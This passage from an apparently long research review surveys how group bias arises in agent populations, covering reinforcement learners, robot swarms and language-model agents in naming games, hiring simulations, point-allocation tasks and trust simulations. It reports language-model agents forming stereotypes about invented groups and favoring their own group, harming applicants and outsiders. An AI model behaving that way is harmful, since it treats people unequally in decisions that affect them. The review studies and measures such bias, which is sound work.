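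People behaved similarly in the same task. Gelpí and colleagues had 447 participants play either an agent or the decider, opposite recorded behavior from the simulation. Deciders relied on group color, and those who saw the fully replaced population overestimated the share of group members with the typical skill by 19 percentage points. Their support for social hierarchy, measured by questionnaire, made no meaningful difference to how much they stereotyped.

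This experiment is strong evidence that a bias can persist, but it doesn't show one arising from nothing. The label predicted skill at first, which violates the condition that tags be arbitrary. The newcomers also learned from rewards instead of copying older agents. They inherited a belief about which group does which job, but no preference for their own group.

### Language models that settle on a word

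Experiments with language-model agents have tested how conventions form from an arbitrary start, though without groups. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used the naming game, in which a program repeatedly pairs two agents at random and each picks a name (here a letter) from the same list. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The prompt does not mention a wider population, so the agents are not trying to reach a general agreement.

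In their main experiments, Ashery and colleagues had populations of 24 agents choose from ten letters. They tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with every agent in a population running on the same model. All the populations agreed on a letter, and all except those using Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by round 15. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did those choosing from 26 letters.

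Some letters became the convention much more often than others. In some cases, individual agents preferred the winning letter from the start. For example, when the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A. But groups also developed a preference when agents with empty memories showed no significant bias. With only Q and M on the list, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction. That share rose to 56.3% by the third interaction and increased further in later ones.

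The cause was an asymmetry in how the model responded to past rounds. After a round in which an agent played M and its partner played Q, then one in which the agent played Q and its partner played M, the agent chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in this history, it should have chosen Q equally often, but it did so only 45% of the time. The agents were therefore unbiased only while they had no history. Their later preference came from how the model already responded to certain histories, which arose as the agents played the game.

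Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models were drawing on their training data. The original researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they deliberately chose a well-established game, and that populations favored certain words even when individual agents had started without a preference. This shows that testing agents' first choices is not enough to predict the outcome, but it does not rule out training data as the source of the populations' preference. More generally, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a language model told it is playing a public goods game is likely to recognize the game from its training.

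Once a population had agreed on a letter, a committed minority that always used the other one could sometimes convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Conventions that a model's responses favored were much harder to overturn.

### Larger populations and more predictable outcomes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the same game with two words at a time and much larger populations. With a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in 1,365 states. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate the population without running the model at each step.

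The experiments tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them names of social groups. Interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preference, reverse it, or create one where they had started neutral. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Populations running on Qwen and Phi agreed on "her" rather than "his", while those on GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his", although the individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences.

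These are biases toward a convention, not a group. An agent that says "her" to match its partner does not treat women better, and the agents belong to no group they could favor. The words have social meanings only because Flint and colleagues chose word pairs already known to reveal biases in language models.

Their results on population size still bear on whether groups could develop separate conventions. When populations running on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", larger populations agreed on "African" more reliably. If two separate groups of the same size each played this game, we can calculate how often they would end up with different words:

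| Agents in each group | Chance of agreeing on "African" | Chance that two groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) | Under 1% |

In the model by McElreath and colleagues, tags become useful only if the groups follow different conventions. Large groups running on the same language model would seldom do so, at least in this game. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another. Groups running on different models could follow different conventions at any size, as the results for "her" and "his" suggest, and the model's name would then be an informative tag. Flint and colleagues did not test mixed populations, so nobody knows whether such groups would keep their separate conventions after meeting.

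### Strategies passed between generations

Agents in the naming game learn only from what their partners do, whereas *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) lets language-model agents pass on explicit advice. Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource and write a one-sentence strategy. Over 12 rounds, they take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can give any amount, and the recipient gets twice as much. No two agents meet twice, but donors see what the recipient gave in its previous turn as donor, and up to two earlier donations in that chain.

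The six agents with the most resources then survive, and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, then writes its own strategy by modifying those strategies. This is a form of payoff-biased copying, except that the copier rewrites what it copies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

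Cooperation rose in populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined in those running on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agents' written strategies changed accordingly. In examples from Vallinder and Hughes, the planned opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth for Claude, and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. Starting conditions also seemed to matter. The two Claude populations that failed to build up cooperation gave an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, while the three that succeeded gave 50% to 54%.

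Selection may not be the only cause. Newcomers running on Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and newcomers running on GPT-4o were often less generous. Each model may therefore shift strategies in its own direction whenever it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not test this rigorously. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different setting with a neutral condition that has no selection. Such a control is especially important for studying group bias, because a model that has learned group loyalty from human text might add it to the advice even if favoritism brought no advantage.

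### The missing experiment

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents no group labels, but they suggest that future work could divide agents into subsets that mostly interact among themselves. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have combined their generations of agents with arbitrary groups. The closest is *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, in which eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocate points over ten rounds. It tests whether agents conform to favoritism they have observed, but not whether they pass it on to newcomers.

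The missing experiment would need few changes to the original. Researchers could split the twelve agents into two groups of six and show donors each recipient's group name and past donations. In the first round, the difference between what agents give to insiders and outsiders would measure the effect of the label, since no agent would have seen any donations yet. Researchers could then track this difference across generations.

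Researchers would need at least two further versions of the experiment to find out why a gap grew. In one, the program would choose the survivors at random but still pass on their advice. If the gap grew just as much, the cause would be the way the model rewrites strategies rather than the success of agents that favor their own group. In the other, newcomers would receive no advice, so any gap among them would have to come from the label itself or from what they saw during their own generation.

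A third version could test how the bias persists. After several generations, the researchers could delete every mention of groups from the advice and replace the agents a few at a time, as Gelpí and colleagues did. If newcomers still came to favor their own group, the bias must have come from the older agents' behavior or from training. The newcomers in the version without advice would show how much comes from training alone.

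## Bias that agents learn from their own uneven experience

Agents can also come to favor their own group without copying anyone. An agent that learns only from its own rewards may meet mostly members of one group early on, and learn to seek them out before it discovers that other partners are just as good. The clearest example is the reinforcement learners trained by Köster and colleagues, which have no way to copy one another's strategies. Whenever bias appears in a population whose members do imitate one another, this kind of individual learning is the main alternative explanation.

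### Eight red agents and eight blue ones

Each of the sixteen agents has its own network. Eight at a time enter a two-dimensional world, where they gather red, green and blue resources. Each agent sees an area of 88 × 88 pixels around itself. Once two agents have each picked something up, either can fire a short-range beam at the other, and both receive a reward that depends on how well their collections match. The program multiplies the two agents' amounts of each resource and adds the products. If one agent holds four red items and one green, and the other holds three red and two blue, the reward is proportional to 4 × 3 = 12. If the second agent holds three green and two blue instead, it is proportional to 1 × 3 = 3. Agents therefore gain by collecting the same resource as their partners, but the agents' own colors do not affect the reward.

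The agents train on two servers that run the same game. On the in-group server, all eight players have the same color. On the mixed server, the split ranges from 8:0, where the colors never meet, to 4:4. Each agent plays about half its episodes on each server, so even the most mixed version leaves it mostly among its own color. Counting an agent's companions on both servers gives these shares:

| Split on the mixed server | Companions from the out-group, overall |
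|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0% |
| 7:1 | 13% |
| 6:2 (standard) | 21% |
| 5:3 | 27% |
| 4:4 | 29% |

Every 5 million training steps, the researchers copied some of the agents, switched off learning in the copies and gave them a dual-choice test. Each copy entered a small arena with two immobile agents, one red and one blue, and the researchers recorded which one it interacted with. An unbiased agent would choose each color half the time.

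Ordinary play is a poorer measure of an agent's bias, because interactions also depend on what the other agents do. Köster and colleagues took agents that had trained only on an evenly mixed server and placed them with agents from the standard condition, with learning switched off for all of them. The mixed-server agents then interacted more within their own color, because the standard agents sought out partners of their own color. Counting interactions alone would therefore have overestimated the mixed-server agents' bias.

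### How contact changes the bias

In the dual-choice test, red agents preferred the red partner and blue agents preferred the blue one. The preference was strongest when the two groups never met in training, and it weakened as the out-group's share of the mixed server grew. If the two groups had any contact, the preference also declined during training.

Making the groups look more alike reduced the bias. The researchers replaced red and blue with a pair of purples and then with a closer pair, which cut the distance between the groups' color codes from 212 to 141 and then to 71. A network that has learned to approach one shade responds similarly to a close shade, so what an agent learns about its own group carries over to the other.

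Both groups remained strongly biased when a wall separated the colors, even though agents could see the other color past it. Another layout divided the world into eight cells, seven of which had starting points for only one red and one blue agent, so an agent in one of these cells could interact only with the other color or with nobody. The bias disappeared in this layout, except in the 8:0 condition, where the other color was never present.

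Different conventions in the groups might also explain the bias. If reds mostly collected green items and blues mostly collected blue ones, agents would earn higher rewards by preferring their own color, as in the model by McElreath and colleagues. Köster and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only one kind of resource per episode, so that the groups could not form different conventions about what to collect. They consider this explanation ruled out and attribute the bias to familiarity.

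The experiment meets the conditions for spontaneous bias, although its designers created the unequal contact by adding the in-group server. The agents developed a preference from that unequal contact on their own.

### Why the bias forms quickly and fades slowly

A much simpler learner shows why the bias rises and then falls. Suppose an agent keeps one estimate for each color of how rewarding a meeting will be. Both estimates start at 0, although meetings with either color are really worth 1. Each meeting moves the estimate for the partner's color 10% of the way toward the true value. After n meetings with a color, the estimate for it is

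1 − 0.9ⁿ

The agent's bias is the gap between its estimates for its own color and the other one:

| Meetings with the out-group | Gap after 20 meetings | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| None | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bias forms because the estimate for the agent's own color rises first, and it fades as that estimate soon reaches its ceiling and the estimate for the other color catches up. The bias takes longer to fade than to form because the agent meets few outsiders, and a biased agent meets even fewer because it chooses its own color whenever it can. If this reduces the out-group's share of meetings from 20% to 5%, the agent needs 400 meetings instead of 100 to bring the gap between the estimates down to 0.12.

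This depends on the agent expecting little from strangers. If both estimates started at 2, the agent's estimate for its own color would fall first, and it would seek out the other color. A low starting estimate is probably closer to an untrained network, which has not yet learned that approaching anyone brings a reward.

The agents in the experiment also had unusually good conditions for losing their bias. They could not permanently avoid agents of the other color, and meeting them was just as rewarding as meeting agents of their own color. Köster and colleagues compare this with the contact hypothesis in social psychology, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially under favorable conditions. Even so, the bias appeared early and took substantial training to diminish. Agents that can choose their partners freely may never gather enough evidence to correct it.

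### One bad partner

An agent's opinion of a group also depends on whether it can tell the members apart. In a further experiment with a 7:1 split, each agent had a single distinctive pixel. In each group, interacting with one particular agent froze both participants for longer than the usual 16 steps. The researchers varied the length of this longer freeze from run to run.

Agents learned to avoid the harmful partner in both groups when the delay was long, and in neither group when it was short. At intermediate delays, they avoided the harmful member of their own group but were worse at recognizing the harmful outsider, because they had met it less often. When the distinctive pixel was darker, agents needed a longer delay to learn to recognize anyone.

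Suppose each group of eight has one harmful member. Meeting that member is worth −1, and meeting any other member is worth 1. An agent that cannot tell outsiders apart will correctly estimate their average value as (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. In its own group, it avoids the harmful member and gets 1 every time. More meetings will not close this gap unless the agent learns to recognize individual outsiders.

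Group bias was stronger in runs where agents were much better at recognizing the bad partner in their own group than the one in the out-group. The correlation was 0.63 with the brighter pixel and 0.58 with the darker one, over 13 runs each. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents generalize from one bad partner to the whole out-group. The correlation does not show which comes first, since agents with a stronger bias also meet fewer outsiders and have less chance to learn to tell them apart.

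### When color does predict behavior

For these agents, a partner's color was unrelated to its quality. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examines what agents learn when the two are related. It defines statistical discrimination as choosing partners by a visible trait that tends to go with the desired quality, when that quality is harder to observe.

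They first calculate what such a shortcut costs. Their agents play a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is best for both players, so neither gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, cooperating with a defector pays 0, and half of the partners chosen by color turn out to cooperate. Their formulas then give these total payoffs:

| How the agent chooses partners | Over 2 rounds | Over 8 rounds |
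|---|---|---|
| By color, and never leaves a partner | 3 | 12 |
| By color, but leaves a partner that defects | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| By color once, then by watching how everyone behaves | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Knows from the start who cooperates | 6 | 24 |

An agent that leaves defectors meets about one, on average, before it finds a cooperator, so it loses about 3 points however long the game lasts. An agent that never leaves a partner gets half the possible payoff, so its loss grows with every round.

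Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues then trained reinforcement learners in a simulated boat race. Six purple or teal agents pair up to row across a river and collect apples on the other side. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. An agent can also flail, which moves the boat only 10% of the time and deducts half a point from a partner who is paddling. Each agent wears a 2 × 2 pixel badge that identifies it for the whole episode, so the others can remember who rowed well.

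Every type of agent tested still relied heavily on color. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier moments, discriminated less, as did agents whose training populations had less bias. Memory probably helps because an agent must remember its partners' past behavior to judge them by it.

This is weaker evidence of spontaneous favoritism than the experiment with red and blue agents, because color was not an arbitrary tag here. Statistical discrimination also does not necessarily favor an agent's own group. If purple agents row better, a teal agent can learn to prefer them too.

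### Robots that remember one another

Agents can develop a similar bias without visible tags if they remember individual partners. In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) study a robot swarm that searches for resources and plays a communication game. Each robot remembers its past interactions with every other robot and adjusts its willingness to interact with each one accordingly. In-group bias emerged under varying conditions, including different memory sizes, group sizes and distributions of resources.

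An earlier model by an overlapping team shows how this can happen. In *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution*, Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues simulated 50 robots, 25 at each of two nests. When two robots meet, they may play a version of the naming game, in which the speaker sends the hearer a word. If the hearer already knows the word, the game succeeds and both robots forget all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

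The probability s that one robot will agree to play with another is updated by the rule

new s = k × (games won / games played) + (1 − k) × s

where k is the number of games the two have played, divided by 10 and capped at 1. Suppose s is 0.5 and the pair have won four of their five games. Then k is 0.5 and s rises to 0.65. If they have won only one of the five, s falls to 0.35. A robot that refuses to play drives the other back to its nest.

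Robots from the same nest meet more often, so they agree on words sooner and become more willing to interact. Refusals also keep robots near their own nest, where they mostly meet nest mates. The robots can't tell which nest another robot comes from. They favor particular partners, which looks like in-group bias to an observer who knows where the nests are. When both nests were in the same place, the two halves of the swarm behaved alike.

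In this earlier model, the robots learn their willingness to interact from their own successes and failures, but they copy words from one another. Copying therefore helps cause the bias, because nest mates become better partners only by adopting the same words. The bias may also fade once the nests agree on a word. Cambier and colleagues acknowledge that the robots might eventually become as willing to interact with other nests as with their own.

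### Language models that sort invented groups

Language models can develop a bias from their own experience within a single conversation, without further training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, asked models to act as a hiring consultant in a fictional city. The applicants came from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw one vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model did not know this.

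The 20 possible jobs fell into four types based on whether people associate them with high or low competence and high or low warmth. Doctors, for example, count as high in both and janitors as low in both. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and prompt style, with the jobs in a different order each time.

The consultant belonged to none of the four groups, so any preferences it developed were stereotypes about which group suits which job and could not be in-group favoritism. The psychologists who designed the original experiment for people left participants out of the groups to reduce the influence of group loyalty.

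### Measuring how far the groups are sorted

The main measure is the stratification index, which is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that fall in job type j, the group's entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

With four job types, H is 2 when the hires are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall in one type. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it also runs from 0 to 2. The index is 1 if each group works in two job types equally often. It is 2 if each group works in only one type, for example if every Tufa becomes a doctor or a teacher, which are the same type, and every Weki becomes a janitor or a cashier, which are also the same type.

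| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random draws seldom fall evenly across four types. An index of 0.84 roughly means that a group's jobs are spread evenly over 2.2 types, and an index of 1.39 roughly means that they are spread evenly over 1.5.

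The index measures sorting but does not detect a general preference for one group. If it weights each group by its number of hires, as in the derivation by Wu and colleagues, a consultant that hired Tufas for every job would score 0.

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones from the same families. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. Yet newer models usually do better on bias tests that ask single questions about real social groups, so a model that does well on them may still treat groups unequally over many decisions. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

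The effect also appeared outside hiring, in two tasks that offered no points. The average index was 1.13 when models assigned refugees to cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military branches.

### Variation between runs

If a model had learned from human text that a name like "Tufa" suits a doctor, it should make similar assignments in every run. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how much each group's distribution of jobs differed between runs, on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (no overlap). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that mostly supplied doctors in one run often supplied janitors in another.

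A comparison with real groups strengthens this evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash applicants described as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and jobs that people associate with those groups. The stratification index was again high (1.21 to 1.52), but the variation between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30. Stereotypes learned from human text therefore look different from those the models formed about the invented groups.

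Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception when it answers directly. Its variation with the invented groups was only 0.30, as low as some of the results for real groups. Claude Sonnet 4, which has the second-highest index in the table, may therefore have started with associations of its own.

The researchers also checked for such associations by asking models to fill a single vacancy before the models had seen any results. They combined 400 of these first choices for each model and prompt, and obtained indexes between 0.03 and 0.23. They judged these to be well below the level for random assignment, but they seem to have used the figure for 40 choices, which is 0.25. Chance has less effect on larger samples, and by a standard approximation, 400 random choices would give an index of about 0.02. So some models probably did start with a slight preference, most clearly Claude Sonnet 4 (0.23) and Qwen 2.5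 72B (0.19) when answering directly. These preferences are much weaker than the sorting that appeared during the game.

The variation between runs is good evidence that most of the particular stereotypes were new, but the readiness to form them could come from training on human text. In the naming game, too, language models had no significant preference at first but developed one through how they responded to certain histories. The hiring prompt may also have encouraged sorting, because it stated that jobs may require different kinds of skills but gave no information about the applicants except their group.

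### Locked in by early success

The explanation for these stereotypes comes from research on people. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form false beliefs about groups by exploring in a way that makes sense at each step. Someone who has hired a successful Tufa doctor has a good reason to hire another. But each time they do, they learn nothing about how well the other groups would have done.

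This effect can be strong even under a simple hiring rule. Suppose a consultant picks a group at random for the first vacancy of each job type, then keeps hiring from that group until someone fails. Each type has about ten vacancies. If 90% of hires succeed, the chance that the first group fills all ten is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If only 10% succeed, the consultant will usually switch groups after the first hire. Consistent with this, most models sorted less when Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%.

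Early lock-in does not hurt the consultant's results here. Any way of hiring produces an average of 36 successes in 40 rounds, so the model never receives a signal that it should try other groups. The applicants, however, lose access to some kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models explore too little even when exploring would help. They gave each group a different success rate in each job type, from 75% to 90%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers conclude that early results influenced the models too strongly.

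But this test would have been hard for anyone. Even if a consultant spread its hires evenly over 80 rounds, it would see only about five people from each group in each job type. The best group would succeed five times out of five 59% of the time, and the worst group 24% of the time. So a consultant that explored carefully would often be wrong too, though it should do somewhat better than chance.

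Separate evidence suggests that language models explore poorly. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* reports that GPT-4o reasoned more briefly and explored less well than a DeepSeek reasoning model. Inside the models, information about uncertainty and the choice itself appeared in earlier layers than information about how much a choice would open up new options, so the models may settle on a choice before considering its value for exploration. Longer reasoning does not seem to prevent stereotyping, though, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.41 in the hiring game, well above the human level.

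Lock-in could produce in-group favoritism if the decision-maker belonged to one of the groups and met members of its own group first. The red and blue agents were in that position, but they kept meeting outsiders whether or not they sought them out, and their bias faded. A consultant that chooses every hire itself can go through all 40 rounds without testing its first impression.

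## What a group label alone does to language-model agents

Unlike the hiring game, most experiments on group bias in language-model agents assign the agent to a group, often with a single line in its prompt. A label effect is favoritism that this line produces before the agent has seen anyone act.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

The broadest survey of the underlying tendency toward in-group favoritism, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024), studied language models without using agents. The researchers collected 2,000 sentences from each of 77 models, all beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify them as positive, neutral or negative.

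Of these models, 56 could simply continue the opening words "We are" or "They are". In 52 of them, sentences about "we" were more likely to be positive, and in 50, sentences about "they" were more likely to be negative. Across all 56, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". The percentages of sentences differ by less than the odds do. If 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, 93% higher odds would mean that 56% of the "We are" sentences were positive.

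Hu and colleagues call the first result in-group solidarity and the second out-group hostility. But both measures compare "we" with "they", without a neutral opening such as "People are" as a baseline. As with the awards of 7 and 5 points or 5 and 3, the comparison shows a gap but not whether the models write unusually well of "us" or unusually badly of "them".

Human writing has the same gap. In four large collections of web text that developers use to train models, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher after "They are". Of the 56 models, 44 were statistically indistinguishable from this human average on the first measure and 42 on the second.

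Many of the models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Chatbots go through further training to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. These tuned models generally showed less bias, and in several of them one or both of the gaps were not statistically significant. However, most of them could not continue a bare "We are", so Hu and colleagues asked them to finish the sentence and added some web text as context. A few models could handle both prompts, and the new prompt reduced both gaps in one of them and increased both in another.

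Compared with their base models, models trained to follow instructions were less negative about "they" but not reliably less positive about "we". Training on human preferences reduced both the negativity and the positivity, although the change of prompt may explain part of that. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar gaps between "we" and "they" in Chinese. Tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment there too, but gaps in toxic language were more persistent.

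These sentences show what models associate with two pronouns, but not that a model would treat anyone worse. The pronouns also do not refer to arbitrary groups. Companies and clubs often begin descriptions of themselves with "We are", which may account for some of the positive sentences.

### Dividing points between two strangers

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior with a version of the 1971 experiment. The researchers created 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, described each as a middle-school student, and split them at random into two equal groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each listing the points two other students would receive. The agent knew only those students' ID numbers and groups, and it received no points itself.

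Column 1 was best for the first student, and column 13 was best for the second. If the students belonged to different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so choosing a low column number meant favoritism. The researchers used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the in-group member gained. Each pair of payoffs in the table gives the in-group member's points first.

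| Outsider's loss per point gained | Column 1 | Column 7 | Average choice, both in own group | Average choice, one in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 12 and −21 | 0 and 0 | 6.78 | 4.67 |
| About one point | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 6.84 | 4.17 |
| About half a point | 19 and −14 | −2 and −2 | 6.78 | 2.84 |

Agents chose columns near the middle when both students belonged to the same group, whether their own or the other one. When the students came from different groups, the agents' choices moved toward column 1. When the researchers swapped the two rows of one payoff set, the choices moved toward the other end, so the agents were not just choosing low numbers.

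The last row shows how much the label changed agents' choices. Its middle column takes 2 points from each student, while either end gives the pair 5 points in total. When both students came from the same group, agents usually accepted the loss to keep the result equal. One agent chose column 7 for two members of its own group and again for two outsiders, and explained both choices as fair. When the students came from different groups, the same agent chose column 1, which gave 19 points to its "classmate" and −14 to the outsider. In the first row, favoritism reduces the total from 0 in the middle to −9 in column 1, but agents still moved partway toward column 1.

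The bias disappeared when the prompt said everyone in the other group was human. The average choices between groups were then 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, about the same as for two students from one group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model absorbed group bias from human writing and separately learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which it applies only when it believes humans are involved. Their results fit this account but come from one small model.

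The averages also reflect more than the label. Agents wrote a short reflection after each trial and kept it in memory, and their choices between groups became more biased as the trials went on. The trial instructions did not show how anyone else had allocated points, so the agents were probably influenced by their own notes rather than by each other. When the out-group was human, the differences shrank over time instead.

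### Twenty agents over 500 turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, studied how a group label affects agents that interact directly. Each simulation had ten agents in a group called Kappa and ten in a group called Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired a random agent with a random partner, and the agent chose how to act toward that partner.

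Every agent had a trust score for each of the others, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment raised both partners' trust by 0.15, cooperation by 0.20 and an offer of alliance by 0.10. Criticism lowered trust by 0.15 and gossip by 0.05, while a neutral reply left it unchanged. Agents saw their own trust scores and a summary of past events before each choice. The general instructions did not mention groups or competition.

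Lee compared three conditions. In the first, agents did not see which group their partner belonged to. In the second, they saw everyone's label. In the third, they saw the labels but could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. Lee ran 20 simulations per condition with each of six open models, for 360 in all. The trust gap is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group.

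| Model | Trust gap, labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, with scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

All six models favored their own group when labels were visible. When labels were hidden, the gap between how they treated in-group and out-group partners was near zero, as expected, since an agent that cannot see its partner's group cannot favor its own. The hidden-label result confirms only that the simulation itself does not create a gap.

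Scarcity did not increase the trust gap in any model. This is weak evidence about competition, since each agent had a separate budget and neither group could win anything from the other. The budget hardly limited the Llama agents, because they almost never cooperated. They gave more compliments to everyone, which left less room for favoritism.

The differences in individual actions were larger than the trust gaps. When labels were visible, Llama agents complimented in-group partners 11.9 percentage points more often than out-group partners, and OLMo agents cooperated with in-group partners 6.3 points more often. Qwen3 agents complimented their own group 14.6 points more often and cooperated with it 15.8 points more often, and they gave neutral replies to outsiders 30.1 points more often. The differences are reported as 5 to 16 points in the paper's abstract and 6 to 30 in its main text, and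 the upper limits match Qwen3's figures for cooperation and neutral replies, respectively.

The model-by-model figures fit the recorded changes in trust. Multiplying each of Qwen3's two differences by the value of its action and adding the results gives 0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20, or 0.054, the same difference Lee reports in the average trust change per turn.

### How a small difference adds up

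Among the Llama agents, reciprocation turns such differences into a lasting trust gap. About 85% of their actions were compliments, with a difference of 11.9 points between groups, so they complimented roughly 91% of in-group partners and 79% of out-group partners. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust, so a meeting within a group raises trust by an average of 0.018 more than a meeting between groups (0.12 × 0.15).

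Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair meets about 2.6 times in 500 turns. Because a compliment raises both agents' trust in each other, the gap should grow to about 2.6 × 0.018 = 0.047. If a compliment raised only the giver's trust, each agent's trust in a given partner would have half as many chances to rise, and the gap would be about 0.024.

The measured gap was 0.033. It fell short of 0.047 because trust can't exceed 1, and four compliments are enough to reach that ceiling. Allowing for the ceiling, and assuming that agents keep complimenting at the same rates, we can calculate how the gap would develop:

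| Turns | Average trust within groups | Average trust between groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.815 | 0.783 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.955 | 0.933 | 0.022 |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.002 |

Lee found that the gaps were still growing at turn 500 and expected them to widen further in longer runs. Under these rules, however, the gap between Llama agents would soon begin to close, because hardly any actions reduce trust and even trust between groups eventually reaches its maximum. The gap would last only if agents became less friendly toward outsiders over time, or if trust faded without contact.

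Lee also offers a rule of thumb that each percentage point of difference adds about 0.012 to the trust gap. The rule predicts a gap of 0.14 for Llama's 11.9-point difference, more than four times the measured gap. The paper's own check comes closer only because it combines Llama's 5.3-point difference under scarcity with the trust gap measured without scarcity.

### Why counting actions misses the bias

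A developer who counted how often agents criticized, gossiped or complimented would not have detected the discrimination in Lee's simulations. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model when labels became visible. The overall share of each type of action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in Llama and 1.3 in Gemma.

The Llama figures show why. An agent has nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other. If it compliments 91% of the first and 79% of the second, it still compliments about 85% of partners overall, because the higher rate in its own group offsets the lower rate in the other.

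The totals changed more in the other four models, by 3.4 to 9.8 points. Qwen3 agents, for example, replaced some of their compliments with cooperation. But the totals could change this way even if agents treated everyone alike, so the developer could not conclude from them that one group was treated worse. To detect that, the developer would have to count actions separately for in-group and out-group partners, or compare how the groups fare in the end.

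### How much of the effect comes from the label

In the main experiment, each agent saw the groups of all 19 others next to their trust scores. Lee repeated the experiment but showed only two labels per turn, the agent's own and its current partner's. Bias fell to 34% of its original level in Llama and 80% in Mistral, and the other models were in between. Two labels were enough to produce favoritism in every model, but showing the labels of all the agents usually made it stronger.

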